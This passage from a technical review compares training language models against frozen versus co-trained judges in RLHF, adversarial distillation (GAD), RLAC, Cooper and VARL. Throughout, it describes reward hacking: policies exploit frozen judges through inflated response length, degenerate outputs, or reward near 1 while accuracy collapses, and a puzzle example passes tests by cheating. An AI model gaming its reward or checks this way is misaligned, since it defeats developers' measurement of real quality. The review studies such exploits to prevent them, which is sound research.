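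It is less clear how much the weights contribute. Because the raw weights vary enormously, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which reduces a ratio of 10²⁰ between two weights to 1.05. They did not report results for retraining the reward model without weights, so some of the benefit may have come from replacing one imperfect reward model with another.

Several differences could explain why continuing worked here and failed for Wolf and colleagues. The reward model was trained on about 278,000 comparisons and was as large as the policy. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, 500 times the weight Wolf and colleagues used, although the two projects' reward scales may differ. The policy was therefore less likely to overoptimize badly in the first stage, and it had less to recover from.

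Retraining more often made the results worse. The gold score was highest when the policy trained on 100,000 samples before each change of reward model, and lower with 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function, PPO's estimate of the expected score, was the cause. They reset it at every change, and it remained inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples. The problem may be smaller for methods such as GRPO, which have no value function to relearn.

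They also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on fresh responses but generates its own labels. It groups the policy's responses by meaning and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from any other. In their own implementation, this method did worse than PPO with a frozen reward model in three of four comparisons, so fresh responses may be of little use without new judgments of them.

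### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining may not correct a reward model's errors even when the new labels are correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can strengthen these errors, because the policy determines which responses the reward model learns from. A reward model too simple to represent people's preferences cannot be accurate for every response. If the policy shifts towards responses that are scored too highly, the new labels cover only those responses, and fitting them may leave the reward model just as wrong about similar ones.

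Their analysis begins with the fact that changing the policy also changes the next reward model, through its training data. The ordinary policy gradient ignores this effect, which is harmless in a GAN whose discriminator is at its optimum. But a reward model minimizes its prediction error, which is different from the score the policy maximizes, so the missing gradient term can matter.

In a simplified form, the missing term subtracts an amount proportional to

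r(x,y) − U(x,y),

where U is the true quality of the response. It lowers the reward of responses that the reward model overrates and raises the reward of those it underrates. Since U is unknown in practice, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the error from two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, and the trainer lowers its reward further.

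The first test used an artificial problem where quality has a single peak in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small network that learned from the latest 50 responses, and each of the 4,000 rounds added five new ones. Under standard training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true quality in this test, it reached the peak. A larger reward model also improved standard training considerably, much as larger reward models helped in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues.

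The test with language models gives weaker support. A policy of 1 billion parameters trained for 500 rounds on the best of eight responses, while a frozen language model supplied the preferences. Gauthier and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited how well it could fit those preferences. Another language model compared the policies' responses to 817 questions. Excluding ties, it chose the corrected policy's response over the standard policy's 63% of the time when the correction used the true preferences, and 55% when the correction used the estimate. There was no run with a frozen reward model, so the test suggests that the correction improves iterated RLHF but does not show that retraining had made the policy worse.

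## Generative Adversarial Distillation: a frozen and an updating discriminator compared

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, November 2025) compares training a language model against a co-trained discriminator with training it against a frozen one. The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), follows the basic plan of the early language GANs but uses large pretrained models and GRPO.

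Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In GAD, the student is the policy and the teacher is the reference source. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose users can see its text but not its token probabilities. Developers without access to those probabilities usually use supervised distillation, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's responses token by token. The student then never trains on its own responses, which reintroduces exposure bias. GAD instead has the student write responses and a discriminator score them.

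### What the discriminator's score measures

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model. The student generates eight responses to each prompt, and each is paired with the same teacher response. The discriminator minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss over these eight pairs, with the teacher's response always as the chosen one. GRPO trains the student using the discriminator's score for each response, D, as the reward.

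Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the best possible discriminator for this loss. Let ρ be the teacher's distribution and π the student's, and take the pairs that contain one response A and one response B. The teacher wrote A and the student B with probability ρ(A)π(B), and the reverse happened with probability ρ(B)π(A). The Bradley-Terry model fits these frequencies when

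D(A) − D(B) = log [ρ(A)π(B) / (ρ(B)π(A))].

The best score is therefore log(ρ(y)/π(y)), plus a constant for each prompt that GRPO removes when it subtracts the average. In the earlier example, the reference source produces A 70% of the time. A scores 0.85 higher than B when the student produces A 50% of the time, the scores are equal at 70%, and B scores 1.35 higher at 90%. The ranking reverses as it does in a GAN, even though the loss comes from RLHF.

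With this score, the student's average reward is −KL(π ‖ ρ) plus a constant. Raising this reward makes the student avoid responses that the teacher would rarely give, even if the student misses some that the teacher gives. Ye and colleagues saw this pattern in a small simulation, where the teacher's outputs formed several clusters and the student could produce only one cluster. Supervised training spread the student's outputs across all the teacher's clusters, while GAD concentrated them on a part of the teacher's outputs that the student could reproduce.

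### Warm-up and alternating updates

The training data consisted of about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat's responses. Training made three passes through them, or about 2,400 steps:

1. **Warm-up, one pass.** The student trains on the teacher's responses by likelihood. The discriminator meanwhile learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's.
2. **Adversarial training, two passes.** At each step, the student writes eight responses per prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO updates the student. The discriminator then trains on the same responses.

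The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001. Training a student with 14 billion parameters took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

### Results against supervised distillation

GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two, so 50 means GPT-4o rated the two answers equally. The table covers the main test set, where the teacher scored 51.7 with an average of 329 tokens per response.

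| Student | Before distillation | Supervised | GAD | Tokens, supervised | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat supervised distillation for every student. On three other test sets, supervised distillation lowered the 14B student's average score from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0. Human annotators agreed with the overall ranking. In almost all comparisons, they preferred GAD's responses more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

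The 14B student scored higher than the teacher it was imitating, although perfect imitation would only have matched the teacher's score. Its responses were a third longer than the teacher's, and GPT-4o may have given them higher scores for the extra detail, so some of the gain may reflect length.

### The frozen control

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's responses for one pass. They then held the student fixed and trained the discriminator for two passes to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it with GRPO.

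After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the frozen discriminator. Its responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536, and no longer resembled the teacher's. With the co-trained discriminator, this did not happen at any point in a much longer run.

The small KL penalty helps to explain the failure. Suppose the frozen discriminator is perfect for the warmed-up student π₁, and the penalty uses π₁ as its reference model. The earlier formula for the best policy under a frozen judge then gives

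π∗ ∝ π₁ (ρ/π₁)^(1/β).

With β equal to 1, this is exactly the teacher's distribution ρ. With β at 0.001, the formula raises the ratio ρ/π₁ to the power of 1,000. If the teacher produces A 70% of the time and the student 69%, the student's new optimum is almost 100% A, so a small difference from the teacher leads to a large overshoot. A co-trained discriminator would begin to score B higher once the student produced A more than 70% of the time, so the same weak penalty does much less harm.

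Real training is less extreme, because the discriminator is imperfect and GRPO rescales the scores. But the calculation suggests that a stronger penalty might have made the frozen discriminator usable, and Ye and colleagues don't report a run with one.

The comparison is also limited because the two versions began with different discriminators. The frozen one trained for two passes against an unchanging student, while the co-trained one had a single warm-up pass against a student that was still learning. The paper gives no quality score for the frozen version, which might have improved before step 300. For the scores they reported, Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with responses of acceptable length. This could hide some growth in length, and the co-trained students' responses still became longer than the teacher's.

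The frozen judge had also learned from origin labels, which makes it a poor stand-in for the reward model in RLHF. An origin label's usefulness depends on the student at the time. If the student's early responses are too short, length is a good clue to their origin, but not after the student starts writing longer ones. A quality label stays valid when the policy changes, since a person who preferred one summary to another would still prefer it. A frozen reward model trained on quality labels can still misjudge unfamiliar responses.

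### Removing the feature that the policy exploits

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran a more closely matched comparison. Their discriminator is a logistic regression on eight features of a response: its length, five topic proportions, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. It separates a 3-billion-parameter policy's responses from 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children. The researchers fitted the initial discriminator the same way in both versions. They then froze it in one and refitted it in the other on each new batch of responses, giving half the weight to recent data and half to the initial data.

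The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained policy to the original one, excluding ties.

| Features | Starting point | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | After supervised training | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| All except length | After supervised training | 83.7% | 84.6% |

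The largest difference again came from length. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but the discriminator's weights on length and squared length were both positive, so its score could keep rising far beyond that. When the policy was trained against the frozen discriminator, its responses grew from 574 tokens after supervised training to 1,480. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration above one of the policy's responses only about 8% of the time. When the discriminator was updated during training, responses stayed near 648 tokens, and it scored the demonstration higher about 54% of the time.

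Without the length feature, freezing the discriminator lowered performance by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Removing one bad feature therefore worked almost as well as updating the discriminator. Developers can't easily do this with a neural discriminator, because its features have no names. Logistic regression is also easy to refit almost perfectly at every step, so it comes closer than GAD's discriminator to meeting the conditions of Goodfellow and colleagues' proof.

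Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, a fixed measure of quality that uses no origin labels. After supervised training, their main policy reached a win rate of 73.8% with the fixed ratings and 85.8% with the updated discriminator. For a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the fixed ratings did better, with 75.9% against 61.8%, so an updated discriminator is not always better than a frozen measure of quality.

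Updating a judge does not always stop the policy from exploiting it. In the image generation experiments of *LVRPO* (2026), the judge was an encoder that measures how well images match text. When the encoder trained alongside the policy, its scores rose sharply, but within 1,500 steps the policy had learned to produce checkerboard patterns that scored higher than natural images. The frozen encoder gave sensible results. Unlike GAD's discriminator, this encoder was not learning to score the policy's output below reference examples, so its updates did not necessarily counter the exploit.

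### Keeping the student and discriminator balanced

Ye and colleagues changed parts of GAD one at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Student | Training | Main test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 7B | Supervised distillation | 49.2 | 48.3 |
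| 3B | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3B | Cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | Supervised distillation | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Without a warm-up, the student started far from the teacher, and the discriminator could tell their responses apart too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurt performance more. The student had already learned from the teacher's responses, but the discriminator could not yet give it useful feedback, and the result was slightly worse than supervised distillation alone. A larger discriminator did not help either student and lowered the 3B student's score by about a point.

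Ordinary GAN classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. At the optimum of this loss, the classifier's score before the final sigmoid is also log(ρ/π), so in theory both losses can give the student the same reward. The difference must therefore come from how the discriminator trains in practice. Ye and colleagues found the Bradley-Terry loss more stable, perhaps because it compares only responses to the same prompt and does not have to put all prompts on a common scale.

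### The multimodal follow-up

*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied GAD's approach to models that answer questions about images. The method was used between supervised training on 1.37 million demonstrations and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The discriminator scores the student's description of the image and its reasoning separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores.

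Generative Adversarial Distillation co-trains the discriminator to avoid "reward staleness", which arises when the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. The paper includes no experiment with a frozen discriminator to test this. The method also drops the KL penalty so that the student will move away from the result of supervised training. A frozen discriminator would probably have been especially easy to exploit in this setting, since nothing else would have limited how far the student moved.

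The adversarial stage lasted 500 steps, so Wang and colleagues gave the version without it 500 extra steps of reinforcement learning to make the comparison fair. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| Supervised training | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Supervised and adversarial training | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 63.3% |
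| All three stages | 66.2% | 69.3% |

Adversarial training barely changed accuracy at first, but it gave the last stage a better starting point. The gap between the discriminator's scores for the demonstrations and for the student's responses rose and then settled, and remained stable when the researchers extended the stage to 900 steps. Without supervised training, the discriminator was too strong for the student. It easily separated the demonstrations from the student's responses, and the 4B model's final accuracy dropped to 49.4%, about ten points below the original model.

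*TAD* (2026) applies the approach to robot control and skips the separate discriminator warm-up. Its student first learns from a different set of demonstrations, so it may behave very differently from the teacher when distillation begins.

### Replications and a failure in mathematics

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, repeated GAD with the original GPT-5-Chat responses, three random seeds and three language models as evaluators. On average, GAD beat supervised distillation for both students and all three evaluators, but often narrowly. For the 7B Qwen student, its margins with the three evaluators were 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, compared with about 1.7 in the original results.

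They also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the student's. In one run, the average was 89%, far from the 50% that a perfect imitation would produce, so the student improved without coming close to the equilibrium of GAN theory. Six of 748 measurements fell below 50%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a "moving-target problem". In their account, the discriminator learns only from the latest responses, so it can forget habits that the student may return to. When they filled half of each discriminator batch with recent past comparisons, only one measurement fell below 50%, and average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points. Older samples had made almost no difference in ScratchGAN and ColdGANs.

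Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, tested smaller students. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD beat supervised distillation on the main test set for three of them but not for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 42.6 with GAD and 43.0 with supervised distillation. They attribute part of the problem to the discriminator's loss, which trains it to separate the student from the teacher but not to rank the student's own responses. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all eight scores are equal. When the scores are nearly equal, as they were in about 8.5% of groups, GRPO magnifies any noise by dividing by their standard deviation.

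The remedy trains the discriminator to spread out each group's scores, then enlarges the bigger differences before GRPO uses them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, it raised the score from 46.1 to 47.4 and cut the average response from 396 tokens to 336, close to the teacher's 329. The extra length of GAD's responses was therefore not necessary for a good score, and may have been a mild form of the exploit that ruined the frozen run.

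GAD did much worse on competition mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter student with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. Accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. Three methods in which the teacher graded the student's solutions reached 61.6% to 65.0%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could easily tell them apart and gave little guidance on which of the student's solutions were better. A discriminator can also recognize the teacher by its style without checking whether a solution is correct.

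## RLAC and Cooper: updating judges corrected by an outside check

GAD cannot check whether the student's answers are right. Two other methods from 2025 also keep updating the judge, but they correct it with an outside check that neither the policy nor the judge controls. In RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), the judge is a critic that identifies one likely fault in a response, and the check determines whether the fault is real. In Cooper, the judge is a reward model that scores solutions to mathematics problems, and a rule-based answer checker helps select its training examples.

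### From every criterion to the worst one

A biography is accurate only if every statement in it is true, and a program is correct only if it handles every valid input. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, turn this requirement into a game between two models. Let R(x,y,c) equal 1 if response y to prompt x satisfies criterion c, and 0 if it does not. The policy should maximize the probability that its response satisfies every criterion, which is

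E[∏ R(x,y,c)], with the product taken over all criteria c.

Each factor is either 0 or 1, so the product is 1 if all the factors are 1 and 0 otherwise. The same is true of the smallest factor, and the objective becomes

E[min R(x,y,c)], with the minimum taken over all criteria c.

A program may accept infinitely many inputs, so nobody can find this minimum by trying them all. A critic κ searches for it instead. The critic is a language model that reads the prompt and the response and then writes one criterion. The average of R over the critic's choices can never be lower than the minimum. It equals the minimum if the critic names a criterion that the response fails whenever one exists. Replacing the minimum over criteria with a minimum over critics gives

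max over π, min over κ, of E[R(x,y,c)], with y from π(y|x) and c from κ(c|x,y).

The critic must see the response before choosing, because different responses have different faults.

Suppose a biography contains 30 statements, 3 of them false. A critic that picks statements at random finds an error 10% of the time, so the biography's average reward is 0.9. A perfect critic would always find an error, so the reward would be 0. A biography with no errors gets 1 with either critic. An imperfect critic therefore makes rewards too high for flawed responses but never too low for correct ones, provided that the check is reliable.

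### Training the critic and the policy

The policy and the critic start from the same language model, and a separate validator computes R. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt (10 for biographies, 8 for programs).
2. The critic names possible faults in each response (4 per biography, 2 per program), and the validator tests them.
3. The policy trains with DPO to prefer responses that passed over responses to the same prompt that failed.
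4. The critic trains with DPO to prefer criteria that exposed a real fault over criteria that were invalid or that the response satisfied.

For biographies, the critic gives the number of a sentence and a short claim from that sentence that the critic labels false. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, since the critic could otherwise win by inventing errors. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia, using part of FactScore, a tool that measures the share of a text's facts that are correct.

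One biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud shows how the critic improved. The biography wrongly stated that a Friday prayer she led took place in an American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the true statement that Wadud is a prominent scholar based in the United States, but after training it identified the error about the mosque.

Checking only the facts the critic suspects greatly reduces the number of checks. With 120 people in the training set, each round needs 4,800 checks. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts, so checking all of them would take about 36,000. Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, an existing method that checks every fact. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model with a FactScore of 0.653, RLAC reached 0.889 with 76,800 checks, and FactTune-FS reached 0.867 with 438,949.

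### A frozen critic for biographies

To test whether the critic needs to keep learning, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write eight-sentence biographies. In a separate test, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The table gives averages per biography for 50 people outside the training set.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Total facts | FactScore |
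|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 31.70 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 21.54 | 0.825 |
| Updated critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 26.42 | 0.817 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 32.67 | 0.607 |

The policy trained with the frozen critic got the slightly higher FactScore, but Wu and colleagues argue that it did so by stating fewer facts rather than by becoming more accurate.

The first half of this reading is correct. The policy stated about a third fewer facts than before training, and almost two fewer correct ones. But only 3.8 of the remaining 21.5 facts were wrong, compared with about 8.2 if it had dropped facts at random. The policy had therefore learned to remove or correct false statements in particular. With the updated critic, the policy also stated fewer facts than before training, but the drop was half as large.

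The advantage of the updated critic is that the policy became more accurate while giving more correct information. It stated 4.9 more facts per biography than with the frozen critic, 3.8 of them correct. The increase in correct facts is probably not due to chance, because their number had a standard deviation of only 0.31 across three runs with the updated critic. The FactScore had a standard deviation of 0.016 across those runs, twice the difference in FactScore between the two critics. Wu and colleagues do not report repeated runs with the frozen critic.

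RLAC's objective does not explain why the updated critic preserved more correct facts. It penalizes false statements but gives no credit for additional true ones, so a very short biography with no errors would receive full reward. The instruction to write eight sentences limits this strategy, but each sentence can still contain few facts.

The critics' success rates give clearer evidence that freezing mattered. Late in training, the validator found that about 19% of the claims flagged by the frozen critic were false, compared with about 40% for the updated critic. On the test biographies, 17.5% of the policy's claims were wrong, so picking claims at random would have worked almost as well as using the frozen critic. The updated critic's success rate was roughly twice what random picking would achieve.

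### A frozen critic for programs

For programming problems, the critic writes a test input but not the expected output. The validator runs a reference solution and the policy's program on that input and compares the results. The training data included no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues generated them with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. The outside check therefore depends partly on another language model and can be wrong.

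The frozen critic became less useful as the policy trained. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The decline probably wasn't caused by the programs having fewer errors, since the policy trained with the updated critic ended up slightly better. The frozen critic's tests had also become minor variations of earlier ones.

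The effect on the policy was small. On HumanEval, the policy scored 93.3% with the updated critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, up from 91.5% before training. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these scores correspond to 153, 151 and 150 solved. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the reference solutions, the policy trained with the updated critic also scored 92.1% on HumanEval, although its average across all the coding benchmarks hardly changed (56.5% against 56.6%). A difference of two problems is therefore weak evidence that updating the critic improved the policy's coding.

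### Replacing the validator's verdicts

With random verdicts, the policy's FactScore was 0.607, slightly below its starting value of 0.619. Training seems to have had almost no effect, which is expected because random verdicts contain no information about which responses are better. Wu and colleagues instead say that noisy validation destabilizes training. The test shows that the adversarial game cannot improve accuracy without informative verdicts, but it does not measure how many mistakes a validator can make before RLAC stops working.

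Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran a less extreme test in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. They applied RLAC to questions about people's feelings, intentions, humor and preferences that no program or encyclopedia can answer, and used a frozen language model as the validator. RLAC changed the 9-billion-parameter policy's scores, averaged over three runs, as follows.

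| Benchmark | Before training | Change with RLAC |
|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (intentions) | 55.25 | +1.50 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.86 | +2.29 |
| UR-FUNNY (humor) | 63.11 | −1.15 |
| PrefEval (user preferences) | 44.72 | +10.55 |

A fallible validator can therefore help, but less reliably. The gain may have been largest on PrefEval because its conversations often state the user's preferences explicitly, which makes claims about those preferences easier to check.

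### Cooper's two updates

The check in Cooper is Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, found that most of its errors were rejections of correct solutions. On a benchmark of solutions with known labels, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%). But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions, because it often failed to recognize answers in unusual formats.

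A learned judge handles varied formats better. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, VerifyRM, that reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution and estimates whether the solution is correct. They trained it on 58,738 solutions on which Math-Verify and another language model agreed. VerifyRM classified 89.4% of the benchmark's solutions correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

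Cooper updates both models at every training step. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy with a small KL penalty. VerifyRM then trains on one pair of solutions per problem:

- **The positive example** is one of the policy's own solutions, drawn at random from those that Math-Verify accepts.
- **The negative example** is a rewritten version of the positive one. An assistant model changes the reasoning so that it leads to a wrong answer, and Math-Verify must reject the result. If it accepts the rewritten solution, the assistant tries again.

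Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the positive example as the chosen one. If the system cannot build a valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem when updating VerifyRM.

Math-Verify checks both examples. Its acceptance of the positive example is strong evidence that the solution is correct, but its rejection of the negative example is weaker evidence that the solution is wrong, because it rejected 37% of the correct solutions on the benchmark. As a second safeguard, the assistant is instructed to give a wrong answer.

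These labels indicate quality, although the two examples also differ in origin. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, VerifyRM learns to give the policy's own correct solutions the higher score.

### Cooper with a frozen reward model

Hong and colleagues compared three ways of training two small policies on 10,000 problems: with Cooper, against a frozen VerifyRM, and with Math-Verify's verdict directly as the reward. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

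| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | Llama 3.2 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6% | 54.6% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.6% | 57.5% | 34.2% | 42.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.7% | 29.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.1% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 42.7% |

(The averages here follow from the five benchmark scores. For the Qwen policy, the paper prints 38.9% with the frozen VerifyRM and 54.9% without training, neither of which matches the individual scores.)

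At first, the Qwen policy did about as well with the frozen VerifyRM as with Cooper, reaching roughly 58% on MATH500. Around step 120, accuracy in the frozen run collapsed while the reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Stopping the frozen run early would have avoided the collapse, but a developer would have needed an outside check to know when, because the reward was still rising.

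Cooper's updates barely changed VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy, which stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The frozen version was almost as accurate at 89.4%, yet the policy learned to exploit it. The benchmark contains solutions from other models, so it does not measure how VerifyRM handles the unusual solutions that a policy finds during training. Dynalize ran into the same limitation with its retrained reward model.

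It is less clear how the updates prevented the collapse. Hong and colleagues suggest that VerifyRM adapts to close the policy's exploits. But the training pairs do not target exploits directly, because the policy's wrong solutions never serve as negative examples, even if VerifyRM scores them highly. Repeated training on these pairs may instead have kept VerifyRM's scores tied to whether the final answer matches the reference. The frozen version also received no new verdicts from Math-Verify, so comparing the two versions does not separate the effect of updating from the effect of the extra labels.

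Cooper outperformed Math-Verify alone by only 0.54 percentage points with Qwen and 0.50 with Llama, and using Math-Verify alone did not require training a second model. Cooper's advantage might be larger where correct answers take more varied forms. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies become stronger, while learned checkers are more accurate on fixed tests but easier to exploit. The paper recommends combining the two. It also reports that classifiers are harder to exploit than judges that generate text, but the collapse of VerifyRM, a classifier, shows that they can still be exploited.

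### A more closely matched frozen control

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) froze a critic and changed nothing else. Their 105-million-parameter policy starts from random numbers, refines them over many steps, and turns them into words only at the end. The critic predicts from the unfinished result whether an exact checker will accept the final answer. Because the intermediate steps are continuous, derivatives can pass from the critic to the policy, as in an image GAN.

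One task was Game24, in which the policy must combine four numbers to make 24. The policy solved 44.0% of the problems before reinforcement learning. In the main version, the critic's final layers kept training on new answers and the checker's verdicts. Accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. When the same initial critic was kept frozen, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%, while the critic predicted success with near certainty.

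Updating did not make up for a poor critic. When the researchers withheld one of the critic's two main inputs, the policy ended at 12.9% even though the critic kept learning. Following the critic's derivatives may make exploitation easier than it is with PPO or GRPO, where the policy receives only scores. The result therefore strongly favors updating in this system, but freezing may be less dangerous elsewhere.

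### New questions, same standard

In a GAN, a good response can lose its high score just because the policy overuses it. The best critic in RLAC depends only on the response and the validator, so a false date counts as an error however often the policy writes it, and a biography with no errors passes every question the critic could ask.

The reward in RLAC is still nonstationary because the critic changes during training. In the earlier example, a critic that picks statements at random gives the biography with three errors an average reward of 0.9. If the critic learns to find an error 60% of the time, that reward falls to 0.4. A faultless biography still gets 1, so it still ranks highest, and the wider gap gives the policy a stronger signal. The ranking of two flawed responses can reverse, however, for example if the critic gets better at spotting false dates and worse at spotting false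 job titles.

The validator also limits the damage when the critic is frozen. A policy can exploit RLAC's frozen critic by making errors that the critic misses or by making fewer claims, but it cannot change whether a claim is true. This may be why the policy in the biography test remained much more accurate than before training, whereas GAD's student and Cooper's policy collapsed when trained against frozen judges. Cooper's check is less direct, because Math-Verify only selects training pairs and the policy still learns from VerifyRM's scores.

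The questions can change even if the judge is not trained. In Ong and colleagues' method, a frozen language model compares the policy's answers in pairs, writes tests that would favor one answer over the other, and checks whether the text or video supports them. On PrefEval, which has free-form answers, writing new tests for the policy's latest answers scored 77.8, while keeping the same tests throughout training scored 46.6. On MOSEI, which has a fixed set of answers, new tests scored 71.7 and unchanged tests 69.4. Each result comes from a single run, and a frozen model is not an outside source of truth. But the comparison suggests that some of the benefit of an updating judge comes from asking about the policy's current answers, which does not require changing the standard for judging them.

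The standard covers only what the validator can test. RLAC's validator cannot detect when a biography omits something important, and Math-Verify does not check the reasoning behind a correct answer. Errors in the validator can also go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues used FactScore both to train the policy and to evaluate it, so if the policy had learned to make false claims that FactScore accepts, the main results would have counted them as correct.

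## VARL: an updating discriminator combined with a test-based reward

RLAC and Cooper use an outside check to keep the judge accurate, but a check covers only part of what people want from a response. A program can pass every unit test and still be a poor bug fix, for example if it replaces a whole function that needed one changed line. Damani and colleagues at MIT introduced VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) in July 2026. It uses the check for correctness and a co-trained discriminator for the rest. Its reference source is a set of demonstrations, usually written by people. To earn a high reward, a response must both pass the check and resemble a demonstration.

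### Multiplying the two scores

The reward is

r(x,y) = c(x,y) × D(y),

where c is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration. A failing response gets 0 however human it looks, so good style cannot make up for a wrong answer. The discriminator's score matters only among responses that pass.

The average reward is also a product:

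E[r] = (share of responses that pass) × (average D among those that pass).

With an optimal discriminator, the second factor is at most one half, and it equals one half when the passing responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. Moderate differences in style lower it only a little. In the earlier example, where the reference source produces response A 70% of the time, the factor is 0.469 when the policy produces A 90% of the time. If a policy went from a perfect match to this mismatch while raising its pass rate from 50% to 65%, its average reward would increase from 0.25 to about 0.30. But if the passing responses looked nothing like the demonstrations, the second factor would be close to zero, and a higher pass rate would hardly increase the reward.

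Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. Since D lies between 0 and 1, the sum also ranks every passing response above every failing one. In the product, though, a low discriminator score cancels most of the credit for passing. Suppose a response passes by cheating and the discriminator gives it 0.05, while an honest attempt fails with a score of 0.6. The sum gives them 1.05 and 0.6, which strongly favors cheating. The product gives them 0.05 and 0, but an honest response that passed with a score of 0.6 would get twelve times as much as the cheating one. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, but the product worked much better on a puzzle where cheating was easy.

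Multiplying the discriminator's score by the test result can weaken the training signal for correctness as well as style when the discriminator is too strong. If the discriminator detects nearly all the policy's output and scores every passing response at 0.02, passing earns only 0.02 more than failing. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores would enlarge this gap, but VARL's version of GRPO omits that step.

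### Why the reward is bounded

The discriminator's output could enter the reward in other ways. The table shows what a passing response would earn under the four functions that Damani and colleagues compared.

| Reward for a passing response | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
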